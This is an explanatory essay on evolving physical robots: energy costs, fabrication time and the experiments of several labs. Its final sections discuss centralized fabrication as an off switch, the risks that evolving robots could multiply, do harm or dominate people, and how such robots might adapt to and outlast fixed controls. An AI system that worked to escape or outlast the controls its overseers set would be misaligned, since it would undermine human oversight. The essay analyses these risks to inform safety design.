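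Winfield's blog post lists three ways to make human-equivalent AI: designing it, reverse-engineering it, and evolving it. His energy estimate covers only evolution, so Grok 4 doesn't show that it was wrong. But it illustrates why an energy limit on evolution is a poor guide to what AI systems will be able to do.

The estimate also assumes that evolution starts from nothing. Winfield accepted that people would not need to repeat all of natural evolution, but his factor of a million still included many complete runs from scratch. Runaway selection in robots would more likely begin with trained controllers. If a useful change then took twenty generations, *g* would be twenty, regardless of what it took to create the first controller.

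Computing also needs less energy than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the same calculation would need about a fifty-seventh as much energy in 2026 as in 2014. Meanwhile, the power supply for AI has grown. Ostrovsky puts the power used by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, and 30 gigawatts for a year is about 1 EJ. At 30 gigawatts, Winfield's 100,000 EJ would take about 100,000 years to supply, but the low end of the corrected range would take about one. That is now physically possible, though it would be an absurd use of the world's AI computing.

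### Simulating, building and running a robot

For robots, it is more useful to compare a simulated body with a real one. The energy needed to test a simulated body depends heavily on what the test includes. Strgar and Kriegman's 2025 search tested about 800 bodies a second. Eight H100 processors running it at full power would have used about 7 joules per body, excluding cooling and the earlier training of the shared controller. More detailed tests need more computing. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks, a simulated humanoid ran 7 to 11 times faster than real time on one processor core, but only 4 to 6 times faster when it also had to process images from three cameras.

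Better software can recover some of this. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, simulated up to about 518,000 steps of a humanoid's movement per second on a single processor. Graphics processors also help, but some algorithms benefit more than others. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedups*, tested 16 evolutionary algorithms and found that two that suited the hardware well ran about 30 times as fast on average. Very large populations became practical, but they improved the results only when the algorithm could use the extra individuals. If the faster processor draws more power, energy use falls by a smaller proportion than running time.

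Real bodies need energy on a different scale. Schneider Electric's *Product Environmental Profile* (2023) covers a small industrial robot arm weighing about 12 kilograms. Manufacturing the arm takes 2,640 megajoules of primary energy, which includes the fuel that power stations burn to make the electricity. Running it for ten years takes 77,100 megajoules, assuming it draws 150 watts and is active 60 per cent of the time. Both figures leave out the arm's control box, which Schneider Electric assessed separately.

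Winfield's 90 joules of electricity correspond to about 240 joules of primary energy on the same basis, so the energy to make one arm would simulate about ten million simple robots. A single battery charge can also take more energy than his entire example, in which a workstation used 2.5 kilowatt-hours to test 100,000 controllers. Humanoid robots need up to 3 kilowatt-hours per charge, according to *Leading the Pack*, an article on their batteries.

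In ordinary service, a robot arm uses about 29 times as much energy running as it took to make. But a breeder who tests a new arm for an hour and then scraps it uses about 1.5 megajoules on the test and 2,640 on making the arm, so reusing parts would save far more energy than shortening the test. Nield, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *What social and environmental considerations are important for socially assistive robotic adoption*, took apart a TurtleBot4, a wheeled research robot of about 5 kilograms, and found that circuit boards and batteries caused more than 60 per cent of its environmental impact. A workshop could also move these parts from one robot to the next fairly easily.

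Yet build time would be a bigger obstacle than energy to evolving robots in hardware. Repeating Winfield's example with 100,000 real arms, all built from new parts, would take about 73 gigawatt-hours of primary energy for manufacturing, less than a quarter of what xAI used to train Grok 4. The arms would contain about 1,200 tonnes of material, mostly aluminium and steel. A rich company could supply the electricity, but at 12 hours per robot, one fabricator would need 137 years, and any number of fabricators would need at least 500 days.

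Changing the software takes even less energy. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives about 6.4 megawatt-hours for training one controller that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, roughly the energy needed to make two dozen of the arms. This figure excludes the language model the controller was built on. The owner can copy the controller to any number of suitable robots using almost no energy, but each additional arm takes another 2,640 megajoules.

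### Energy as the measure of success

Energy also affects which robots selection favours. Most experiments score robots on a task and assume the battery will last. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, gave simulated robots a limited battery and selected them for both speed and remaining charge. The robots became smaller and slower on average. Some survivors had no joints, so they could not move and kept a full battery. After 100 generations, only 9 robots across the ten runs exceeded 7 centimetres per second, compared with 91 when speed was the only goal.

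In a review published in September 2026, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, propose making energy the basis for comparing all such robots. They define success as staying in operation, and a robot stays in operation as long as its energy reserve is above zero. At each time step,

new reserve = old reserve − *P* × Δ*t* + net intake

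where *P* is the power the robot uses and Δ*t* is the length of the step. Net intake is the energy the robot obtains minus the energy it spends getting it, so a robot that drives a long way to a weak charger may lose by the trip. The power has four parts:

*P* = Σ|τω| / η + *k* Στ² + *P*₀ + λ*m*ᵅ

The first part is the mechanical work at the joints, with torque τ and joint speed ω, divided by the efficiency η. The second covers effort that does no mechanical work, such as holding a weight still. *P*₀ is the power the robot uses when idle. The last part is a maintenance term that grows with *m*, a measure of body size such as mass, so evolution can't add material without raising the energy estimate. The constants *k*, λ and α set how heavily these terms count.

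Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that moves in a plane and gains energy each time it touches a target. They compared three ways of adapting. Arms with a fixed body and an evolving controller reached 1.80 targets on average and lasted 2.59 seconds. Arms whose body and controller evolved together reached 3.63 targets and lasted 3.81 seconds. Arms that could also alter their bodies during the test reached all 4 targets and lasted 4.57 seconds.

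This ranking did not hold in every test. In a second set of tests, all three kinds of arm reached four targets in an easy environment, and the ones with fixed bodies lasted longest, at 4.61 seconds. In a harder environment, the arms that altered their bodies again did best, and those whose bodies had evolved beforehand did worst. Xie and colleagues say that the results depend on the settings. There is also reason to doubt the advantage of altering the body, because the equation accounts for the work of carrying material but not the work of rearranging it.

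The choice of charges can determine what counts as success. When Xie and colleagues left out the maintenance charge for a simulated four-wheeled rover, it lasted the full 20 seconds of every test but reached almost no targets. With the charge included, it reached 3.2 targets in the easy environment and lasted 3.39 seconds. Like the jointless robots of 2021, a rover that does very little can score well if staying alive uses little energy.

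Outside the laboratory, a robot that runs out of power stops, whether or not anyone is scoring it or penalizing its energy use. This is the environmental selection that Eiben described. To multiply, however, a robot must also save enough energy to build its offspring. A robot with 100 watts to spare would need about ten months to save the 2,640 megajoules for one small arm, and one with a kilowatt to spare would need about a month. More power shortens the wait, but the need to get rid of waste heat eventually limits how fast machines can copy themselves.

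## Five hundred robots built and tested by a robot arm

Building a robot from parts already on hand saves most of the energy, and much of the time, that a new body would otherwise need. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, used this approach to evolve robots in hardware. In experiments covering 500 robots, a robot arm glued cubes together into small walking machines and placed them in an arena, where a camera measured their speed. A computer then used the results to breed the next generation.

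### A genotype made of building steps

The arm had six joints, a two-fingered gripper and a nozzle for hot glue. It worked with two kinds of cube. The active cubes were 6 centimetres wide, weighed 160 grams, and contained a motor, a battery, a small controller and a Bluetooth link. The motor swung one face of the cube back and forth. The passive cubes were wooden blocks that were 3 centimetres wide and weighed 30 grams.

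Each robot's genotype had one to five genes, and each gene specified one building step. In each step, the arm first turned the structure built so far by up to two quarter-turns. It then picked a cube of the specified type from the stock, turned it if necessary, and glued it on top of the structure at a specified position. For an active cube, the gene also set how far the motor swung and where in the cycle it started, so bodies and controllers evolved together.

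In one example with three genes, the arm set down an active cube, gave it a quarter-turn and glued a wooden cube on top. It then turned the pair twice, added a second active cube and tipped the robot onto another side. A genotype that described only the finished shape might specify a robot the arm couldn't assemble, whereas a list of steps gives the arm a procedure to try. But changing an early step can shift everything the arm adds later, so a small mutation may produce a very different robot.

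After building a robot, the arm moved it to the arena, and the computer started the motors by radio. Fitness was the distance between the robot's starting and finishing points divided by the test time, which was 8 seconds at first and 4 seconds in later experiments. The computer copied the genotypes of the fastest robots unchanged into the next generation. It filled the remaining places by mutation or recombination, and faster robots had a proportionally higher chance of becoming parents. Recombination joined the first few genes of one parent to the last few of the other.

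After each test, people took the robot apart by hand and removed the glue so that the cubes could be reused. The experiments therefore used up little besides glue, and labour and time were scarcer than materials. According to the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, the arm took about 10 minutes to design, build and test each robot. At that rate, a generation of ten took about 100 minutes, and 500 robots took about 83 hours.

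Eiben's rough figure of 12 hours to build a robot is 72 times as long as the arm took. The arm was faster because it did not have to make any parts, and the cubes came with motors and electronics inside. The robots also had no infancy, since each motor had only two settings and both were in the genotype. *Real-World Robot Evolution* points out that the robots had very simple bodies and needed an external computer to drive them.

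Energy was not a serious constraint either. If the arm drew 150 watts, as Schneider Electric assumed for its small industrial arm, building and testing 500 robots would take about 12.5 kilowatt-hours, not counting the glue heater and computers. That is enough to charge a large humanoid robot's battery about four times.

### The results of ten generations

The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. In experiment 1b they built every robot three times, so the total was probably closer to 700 builds than 500.

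| Experiment | Ground | Speed of the best three, first generation (cm/s) | Speed of the best three, last generation (cm/s) | Diversity of bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Hard | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 1b | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1c | Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 1d | Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Soft foam | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

The last column gives the effective number of body types. Brodbeck and colleagues grouped the robots by their number of cubes and how compact they were, then calculated

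effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of robots in each group. Ten equally common types give a value of 10, while a population made up almost entirely of one type gives a value close to 1.

Averaged over the five experiments, the speed of the best three robots rose 88 per cent, from 2.8 to 5.2 centimetres per second. The University of Cambridge says speed more than doubled, which is true of experiments 1b and 1d. Experiment 1c gives the clearest evidence that the bodies improved, because speed still doubled when the researchers fixed the motor settings so that only the bodies could change.

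Chance had a large effect on the scores. The winning robots had quite different speeds from one generation to the next, even though their genotypes passed on unchanged. In experiment 1a the researchers tested each robot five times and used the median. In experiment 1b they built each design three times, swapping the active cubes around in case one motor was better than another. Repeating an 8-second test takes very little time, but only rebuilding the robot can show whether a good score came from the design or from lucky assembly, and that triples the fabrication work. From experiment 1c onwards, the researchers built and tested each robot once.

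They also ran each experiment only once. Robots on carpet ended up more than twice as fast in experiment 1c as in 1b, but with single runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from fixing the motor settings. Mertan and Cheney, working in simulation, could run each of their algorithms 100 times. Selection could supply at most about 30 bits of information over nine rounds of breeding, because each generation had only ten robots.

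### Designs the arm could not build

The arm's hardware ruled out many designs. The gripper could hold at most 550 grams, which limited each robot to three active cubes. Each robot had to fit within 0.3 metres in every direction. It also had to stand unsupported after every building step, with its centre of mass at least 8 millimetres inside the edge of its base. The arm could add a new cube only to the topmost one, because otherwise the gripper might hit the structure.

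Before the arm started building, the computer checked each new genotype with a simple geometric model and replaced those that failed. About 19 per cent of mutated genotypes with one gene failed, as did 55 per cent of those with three. Replacing them took almost no time because it happened in software, and the computer needed only about 2.2 attempts on average to find a valid mutation of a robot with three genes. But the failures narrowed the search, because the more cubes a robot had, the smaller the share of its possible offspring the arm could build.

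Even among the designs that passed, about 4 per cent of builds failed, for example because the glue did not hold or the arm hit the structure. These robots received a fitness of zero. Selection therefore favoured robots that were easy to build as well as fast.

To find out how much the hardware restricted the search, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genotypes and calculated the resulting shapes. With all four limits in place, the effective number of body types was 8.9. It rose to 23.2 when they removed the requirement to stand unsupported, and to 35.6 when they removed all the limits.

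Experiment 2 removed that requirement with real robots. People held unstable robots upright while the arm built them, and switched off any motor that was likely to hit another cube. Diversity reached 10.5, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 in the other experiments, where a single type of body took over after several generations. In experiment 2, new successful types were still appearing in the last generation.

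The extra support may not be the only cause, however. Experiment 2 also started with genotypes that had already done well, added and removed cubes more often, and kept only one winner unchanged in each generation. The calculation with random genotypes is better evidence on the effect of the limits because only the limits changed. It also suggests that many more bodies could have been tried with a stronger gripper, or with a second arm to steady the structure.

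### Robot fish with handmade tails

The Tadros, robot fish that John Long's group at Vassar College evolved to study the origin of vertebrae, took far more manual work. *Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots* (Roberts, Hirokawa and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with one called Preyro. Preyro floated in a round plastic container and swam by flapping a tail underwater. It headed for a lamp, which stood in for food, and tried to escape from a predator robot that did not evolve.

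Three traits could evolve: the number of vertebrae, the size of the tail fin, and the distance at which Preyro detected the predator. Each generation had six genotypes, and the best three became parents. According to Robohub's *Evolving swimming robots to study origins of extinct vertebrates*, every individual used the same motor and circuit board, and the researchers changed only the tail and the code.

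Even so, each tail took at least half a day to make. The researchers cast a gelatin rod, let it harden for an hour, treated it with chemicals for another hour, and stored it for 12 to 24 hours. They then glued on plastic rings as vertebrae and attached the fin. Because the tails varied, the researchers made three for each genotype, or 18 per generation. If a tail broke during a trial, they made a new one and repeated the trial.

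Each tail was tested in three 3-minute trials, for a total of 2.7 hours of swimming per generation. Analysing the videos must have taken much longer. People located the lights on both robots by hand in video with 30 images per second, which is 5,400 images per trial, or nearly 300,000 per generation if they marked every image. Roberts and colleagues attribute the limit of ten rounds of selection to the time needed to build, run and analyse the robots. Faster fabrication would have removed only part of this delay. A camera system that tracked the robots automatically, like the one at Brodbeck's arena, might have saved as much time as faster fabrication.

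The average number of vertebrae rose from 4.7 to 5.7 and then levelled off. With only six genotypes per generation, chance could have produced a change this large, and the traits sometimes drifted by similar amounts when the researchers ran their breeding program without selection. From their analysis, the researchers attribute the first increase to direct selection, and an earlier, shorter experiment with the same set-up gave a very similar result. In later generations, chance and selection on the other two traits also mattered.

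Long's group simulated a simpler Tadro with no predator, running 32 separate populations of 70 robots for more than 500 generations. This came to over a million simulated robots, compared with about 60 genotypes tested in the tank. The group still wanted physical tests because the movement of a flexible tail in water is hard to simulate accurately.

### A robot that changes its own legs

A robot that can adjust its own body can try new designs without new parts. DyRET, a four-legged robot from the University of Oslo, has motors and screws that lengthen or shorten the two lower segments of each leg at about a millimetre per second. A computer can therefore test one genotype after another on the same machine, changing both its leg lengths and its gait.

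Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved DyRET for speed and stability. Each genotype had eight numbers for the gait and two for the leg lengths. They did three runs of eight generations, with eight individuals per generation, for a total of 192 evaluations. Each evaluation took at most about a minute, including adjusting the legs, so a generation took about 8 minutes plus any interruptions.

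They then ran another 192 evaluations with the supply voltage cut from 14.8 to 12 volts, which reduced the motors' speed and turning force by about 20 per cent. A draining battery or worn gears could have a similar effect. To see whether the robot needed to adapt, they took five of the designs evolved at full voltage and tested each ten times at both voltages. The fastest lost 38 per cent of its speed and 17 per cent of its stability, while the slowest was hardly affected.

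The designs that evolved at the lower voltage had shorter legs, which trade speed for force, like a lower gear. On average they used 35 per cent of the available leg extension, compared with 50 per cent at full voltage. They performed about as well as the full-voltage designs at low and moderate speeds, but adaptation restored little of the lost top speed. The fastest full-voltage design reached about 9 metres per minute at full voltage and 5.6 at the lower voltage, where the fastest adapted design reached just over 6.

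Two years later, in *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2020) made ten runs of 256 evaluations each, five on hard carpet and five on soft. At about 30 seconds per evaluation, all 2,560 took around 21 hours, a quarter of the time the arm would have needed for 500 robots. Nearly all the best designs on soft carpet had short lower legs, while the best designs on hard carpet used the full range of lengths.

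DyRET still needed frequent human help. In the 2018 experiments, someone had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or was about to leave the test area. In 2020, an operator carried it back to the start after every evaluation and let it cool whenever a motor exceeded 60°C.

Repeated testing also wore the robot out. Each evaluation increased the risk that damage would distort the results, so the 2020 team alternated between the two carpets to spread the wear evenly. Nygaard, Nordmoen and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* that the motors weakened as they heated up, so a design tested late in a session could score worse than an equally good one tested early. When the team strengthened a part that had broken, the next weakest part often broke instead. Once an experiment had started, they could often only replace a broken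 part with a similar one, because a better part would have given later designs an advantage.

In the breeder's equation, wear lowers heritability. Wear doesn't seem to have affected the 2020 results much, since both the first and the last run on each carpet produced some of the best designs. But it makes very long searches on one machine difficult, whereas a simulated robot is unchanged after a million tests.

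Being able to change shape also burdens the robot at every step. Nygaard and colleagues say the adjustable legs added significantly to its total mass, and the motors have to carry this extra weight even after the best leg length has evolved.

### Which limit came first

None of these experiments ran short of energy or raw materials.

| Robots | What each new design required | Time per generation | What limited progress first |
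|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes assembled by an arm | Reassembling existing cubes | About 100 minutes | Assembly time, and the shapes the arm could build |
| Robot fish | Three new tails | Days to weeks | Manual building and video analysis |
| DyRET | Adjusting its legs | About 4 to 8 minutes | The narrow range of designs, then human attention and wear |

DyRET is the clearest case where faster trials would not have helped much. Early tests in the 2018 project showed little or no improvement after the sixth generation, and the 2020 search on hard carpet levelled off after fewer than 100 evaluations. Evolution quickly found good combinations of two leg lengths and a gait, but it could not add a knee or a fifth leg.

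Much of the human labour would be fairly easy to automate. A second arm could take the cubes apart, and software could track the robot fish. Ten arms working in parallel could also cut the time for a generation of cube robots from 100 minutes to about 10. The slow pace of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that selection would stay slow if machines ran the whole process.

Evolving more useful robots at this speed would be harder. The arm and DyRET both avoided fabrication by using parts that people had already designed and made. Selection could rearrange or adjust those parts, but it could not produce a stronger motor or a lighter battery. A population built from a fixed set of parts may change quickly for a while, but its traits cannot run away beyond what those parts allow.

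More complex bodies also take longer to assemble and offer more ways for a build to fail. In 2026, *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* cited the arm experiment when it called evolution without simulation "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots". Its own robots could have up to 25 joints, compared with three motors for the cube robots, and its researchers built only five of the winners. Fumiya Iida, who led the arm experiment, has suggested using a simulator to pick promising designs and having the arm build and test only those. That would make better use of each 10-minute trial, but the robots would still consist of the same cubes. Evolving the shapes of the parts as well requires a fabricator that makes them during the experiment, as the one in Bristol does.

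## The Autonomous Robot Evolution project and its central fabricator

The fabricator in Bristol belongs to Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), a project to automate the building, training, testing and breeding of robots. Universities in York, Bristol, Edinburgh and Amsterdam began it in 2018 with four years of British public funding. Alan Winfield, one of the project's leaders, described the plan in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018). A 3D printer would make new bodies, a nursery would train the robots, and a mock nuclear plant would test them. Winfield called the evolution of real robots "slow and resource hungry", so a second population would evolve in simulation at the same time. The researchers decided that a single facility should make every robot, so that people could stop the evolution by shutting down the facility.

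### A robot with two parents

The Robot Baby Project in Amsterdam had already completed one life cycle, with much manual work. Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (*Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, 2017) built two robots, the spider and the gecko, from printed blocks, motorised hinges and small computers. Each block took three hours to print, and each robot took about a day to print and assemble.

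Both robots started with random controllers and practised walking while an overhead camera measured their progress. After 30 attempts, which took 20 to 30 minutes, they could cross the arena. Practice was much quicker than construction, but an average of 1.5 motors broke in each run.

A robot counted as an adult once it reached a red light in a corner of the arena. When both robots were there, they confirmed the mating by radio and sent their genotypes to a server, which recombined them. People then printed and assembled the offspring. With only two robots, neither had a choice of mate, so the project demonstrated reproduction and inheritance but not selection.

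### From genotype to working robot

ARE set out to automate construction, the slowest part of this cycle. Its fabricator, RoboFab, prints a plastic skeleton for each robot and adds prefabricated parts that the project calls organs. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes five kinds of organ. Every robot has a head, which holds the battery and a small computer. Evolution determines the number and position of the wheels, joints, sensors and castors (balls that roll freely).

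Production has five steps:

1. Software converts the genotype into a 3D model of the skeleton and a list of positions for the organs.
2. A printer builds the skeleton in layers of plant-based plastic.
3. A robot arm pushes the head into the skeleton, which is still stuck to the printer. Using the head as a handle, the arm then pulls the skeleton free and sets it on a stand.
4. The arm takes the other organs from a store, clips them onto the skeleton and plugs their cables into the head. These are ordinary headphone cables, because a round, tapered plug goes in at any rotation and tolerates a slightly crooked approach.
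5. The robot receives its controller by radio.

The robot then practises and takes its test, and its genotype may go into the next generation. The clips come apart easily, so later robots can reuse the organs, but each skeleton fits only one design. *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the first version of the system, in which people still had to move the skeleton from the printer and attach the wheels. By 2023 the arm could do both.

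### How fast the fabricator worked

Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, timed the production of nine robots. Printing took 4 hours and 3 minutes on average. Letting the printer cool and inserting the head took about 25 minutes, and the rest of the assembly took 3 to 6 minutes. The total was about four and a half hours, nearly 90 per cent of it printing. GOLEM's printer had taken 12 to 22 hours per robot. RoboFab's printer used a wider nozzle and thicker layers, which saved time but made the prints rougher.

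At this pace, a printer running day and night could make about five robots a day. Buchanan and colleagues expected only two, or ten a week, because a laboratory would run the machine during working hours. They estimated how long larger numbers would take:

| Equipment | 20 robots | 100 robots | 200 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One printer (2 robots a day) | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 months | 23 months |
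| Three printers (6 a day) | 1 week | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 9 months |
| Two fabricators with three printers each (12 a day) | 4 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 months |

A laboratory could raise throughput fairly easily by adding printers, because one arm that spends six minutes on each robot could in principle serve about 45 of them.

The estimates don't account for failures, but only 11 of 20 assemblies succeeded. In four cases the arm failed to grip a part, mostly because a person had put the part in slightly the wrong place. Three other failures involved cables, one involved the assembly stand, and one involved a lost message between the computer and the gripper. The arm had no camera or other feedback, so it could not correct a mistake. One error could ruin all the later steps, so somebody had to watch the arm.

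This need for supervision slows production and gives people a chance to intervene, but it probably won't last. Another project's fabricator already uses a camera to locate a tag on each part. The failure rate reflects the arm's inability to see the parts more than any lasting limit on automated assembly.

### Which designs the hardware can realise

Angus and colleagues define the evolvable phenotype space as all the robots that a system's genotypes can specify. The viable phenotype space is the subset that the hardware can build and test reliably. A better simulator can narrow the reality gap, but it does not expand the range of robots that the hardware can build.

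When Hale and colleagues evolved robots in simulation without checking whether RoboFab could make them, some of the robots had overlapping organs, some had more organs than the store held, and some were too large for the printer.

Other constraints became clear only as the team developed the hardware. The printer builds upwards from a flat plate, so every robot has a flat underside, even though the shape of the underside largely determines how well a robot handles rough ground. Surfaces that overhang at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal need temporary supports, which RoboFab cannot remove. The plate is 28 centimetres wide and the base for the head takes up 13 centimetres, leaving only 7.5 centimetres on each side. The arm also needs empty space above every mounting point.

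Electrical power was harder to plan for. Simulated motors can draw any current they need, but in a real robot the current loses voltage on its way through the cables. A two-jointed leg has one cable from the head to the first joint and another from there to the second. The first cable carries the current for both joints, *I*₁ and *I*₂. Each cable has a resistance of about 1 ohm, so by the second joint the loss in volts is

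(*I*₁ + *I*₂) + *I*₂ = *I*₁ + 2*I*₂

with the currents in amps. The system could tolerate a loss of about 2 volts. If the first joint may draw 1.25 amps, the second may draw only 0.37. If the voltage drops too far, the electronics in the joint reset and the leg stops working in the middle of a test. The team therefore allowed no more than two joints in a leg, which ruled out snake-like robots, and the power supply could support at most four walking legs.

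The team made this worse early on by choosing a weaker type of battery over lithium. It wanted robots that could run and perhaps recharge themselves unattended, and lithium batteries need more careful charging. Angus and colleagues cite this decision as a case of ambitious goals getting in the way of realistic ones.

The constraints affected what evolved. The software gave every skeleton a ring around the head so that there was always somewhere to attach organs. There was little room for anything else, so many robots were flat rings that differed only slightly. One rare exception had a wedge-shaped body that slid around the corners of obstacles without having to sense them.

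A population cannot evolve beyond its viable phenotype space, however many generations it has, so the hardware limits runaway change in traits as well as growth in numbers. But engineers can change this space much faster than evolution can explore it. Thinner cables would shrink it, while a stronger battery or a second way of making parts would allow many new designs at once.

### A thousand bodies or a thousand controllers

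Build time also determines how many of the viable designs a project can try. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben compares the 501 days needed for 1,000 physical trials with the time needed to try 1,000 new controllers in a body that already exists. At 10 seconds to compute and install each controller and one minute to test it,

1,000 controller trials = 1,000 × (10 + 60) seconds ≈ 19 hours

Each new body therefore takes about 618 times as long to try as a new controller.

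Even with a hundred fabricators, ten generations of 100 robots would take at least five days at 12 hours per robot, because the generations have to be built one after another. At RoboFab's four and a half hours per robot, they would take just under two days.

These figures include a single one-minute test for each robot and no practice. If every robot tried 1,000 controllers, a generation would take about 31 hours with Eiben's build time and 24 with RoboFab's, so ten generations would take about 13 days and 10 days respectively. Most of that time would be practice, which a faster printer could not shorten.

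### Getting more from each body

Eiben's main remedy is to let each robot learn before selection, so that a breeder doesn't discard a good body that took hours to build because it inherited a poor controller. ARE gave each robot 100 tests. At Eiben's rates, these would take about two hours, far less than building a replacement.

Robots learn faster when they start with a better controller. The Robot Baby Project began with random controllers, whereas ARE's simulated robots could start from an archive of controllers that had worked well before. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* describes printed robots that needed no physical practice, because the researchers trained their final controllers in simulations with randomly varied physics and then ran them unchanged on the robots.

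Another remedy is to filter genotypes before building. A program can reject designs that the fabricator could not make, as the computer did for the cube robots, and also robots that lack a part they need to operate, such as a battery, a sensor or a motor. Each rejection takes little computing and saves a build, or 12 hours at Eiben's rate.

Angus and colleagues found, however, that filtering discarded a large proportion of ARE's designs and reduced diversity, because a promising line of descent ended whenever its offspring were unbuildable. They also tried repairing designs, for example by removing disconnected pieces of plastic. This preserved more diversity, but a small change in the genotype could then produce either no change in the robot or a very large one, which made good designs harder to refine.

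Filtering also works for directed design. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes computational checks that find mechanical failures in AI-generated robots before anyone builds them. The researchers printed one design, a gorilla-like robot with eight joints, and it walked and waved with controllers trained in simulation.

The third remedy, breeding real and simulated robots together, saves the most fabrication. Both populations use the same kind of genotype, so a robot in either one can have a parent from the other. Simulated evolution continues while the printer works, and genotypes that do well in real tests help keep it from favouring designs that work only in the simulator. Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass while a single physical robot was being evaluated.

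Buchanan and colleagues tried a version of this that alternated between evolution in simulation and evolution in physical robots. Each round began with ten simulated populations, which produced 50 designs each. From these 500, the researchers picked five for their performance and novelty, and built them. They tested each physical robot ten times with the controller from its simulation, 80 times with slightly different controllers, and ten more times with the best of those. They then ranked the five robots by performance and by how varied their mutated offspring would be. The top robot supplied the starting point for four of the next ten simulated populations, and the second, third and fourth robots supplied it for three, two and one.

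Four rounds produced 2,000 simulated designs and 20 physical robots. At ten robots a week, building all 2,000 would have taken almost four years, compared with two weeks for the 20.

The task was to explore a two-metre square arena with barriers and a floor of 64 tiles. When the physical robots used their controllers from simulation unchanged, the second generation did better than the first, but the third did worse than the second. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the simulated search may have moved towards designs that transferred badly. They also report an upward trend when they compare robots of the same rank across generations. This trend is weak evidence of progress because it comes from a single run with five robots per generation.

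Most of the selection in this experiment happened in simulation, where choosing 5 designs from 500 provides up to 6.6 bits per round. The hardware results affected only how many populations each of the five robots would start, and giving the better robots more populations provides about half a bit.

The physical tests still mattered, because the reality gap differed between designs. Buchanan and colleagues compared six robots that had each covered 14 to 18 tiles in simulation. On the real floor, wheels tended to catch on the edges of the tiles, so robots with legs did better on average. After the robots had tried other controllers, the wheeled ones improved most. Selecting before learning would therefore probably favour legs, while selecting afterwards would be more likely to favour wheels, so even a seemingly minor choice about when to test can change the direction of evolution.

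Simulation has since become even faster relative to fabrication. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) builds on a method that evaluated 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors. RoboFab would need about 19 years to make that many robots at ten a week. The method saves time by using a controller that adapts as the robot moves and needs no separate training. Le Goff and colleagues applied it to ARE's set of parts and kept the best design found for each combination of features, such as size and number of wheels. A project could choose a few designs from such a catalogue to build.

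All these remedies make evolution in hardware more practical, but they also weaken build time as a safeguard. The 501 days apply only if the fabricator builds every candidate. If a simulator can reliably reject 99 designs in 100, five days of fabrication can complete a search that would otherwise have taken 500.

### The fabricator as an off switch

ARE's researchers relied on centralized fabrication for safety, not on slow fabrication. Hale and colleagues rejected robots that would copy themselves, lay eggs or become pregnant, and called the fabricator an "emergency switch". Central production is also easier to engineer. In a 2014 talk on Robohub, Winfield contrasted an evolution factory with "smart matter" that would mate and replicate without one. The Symbrion project had attempted the smart matter approach with limited success.

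Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, give the fullest version of the safety argument. They point out that evolving robots could do serious harm without human-level intelligence, since large numbers of simple robots might cooperate as ants and wasps do. They describe three risks:

- **Multiplication:** robots reproduce so quickly that they exhaust local space, energy or raw materials, much as locusts strip a field.
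- **Maladaptation:** selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it. Robots that need materials might take stones from houses or rubber from car tyres, or injure people who get in their way.
- **Domination:** robots become better than people at making decisions, or simply more consistent, and begin to arrange people's lives as a parent does a child's. They may be benevolent, but people lose some of their autonomy.

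A central fabricator is the strongest protection against multiplication. At ten robots a week, it adds at most 520 a year, whether ten robots are in service or ten thousand. The population can grow only linearly, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If every robot lasts a year, the population levels off at 520. Exponential growth would require the robots to build more fabricators too.

The store of organs gives people a second way to stop production. RoboFab cannot make motors, batteries or processors, so people could withhold these parts even if they lost control of the fabricator. Eiben and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, in which people control the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs.

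The centre protects less well against maladaptation. It can examine each genotype before building it and test each robot before release, but tests detect only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to look for. A robot that keeps learning may also develop new behaviour after its release. Eiben and colleagues therefore propose forecasting the course of evolution with simulations, which, like weather forecasts, could be useful without being exact. They also propose giving the robots fixed values, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre.

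Shutting down the fabricator prevents new bodies from being built, but existing robots keep running and their software can keep changing. The fabricator's off switch also does little to prevent domination if people have come to depend on the robots' decisions and no longer want to use the switch.

### Why the control might not last

Eiben and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of controls would be enough, because evolving robots could adapt to them. They compare the problem to an arms race in which people would have to keep updating the controls.

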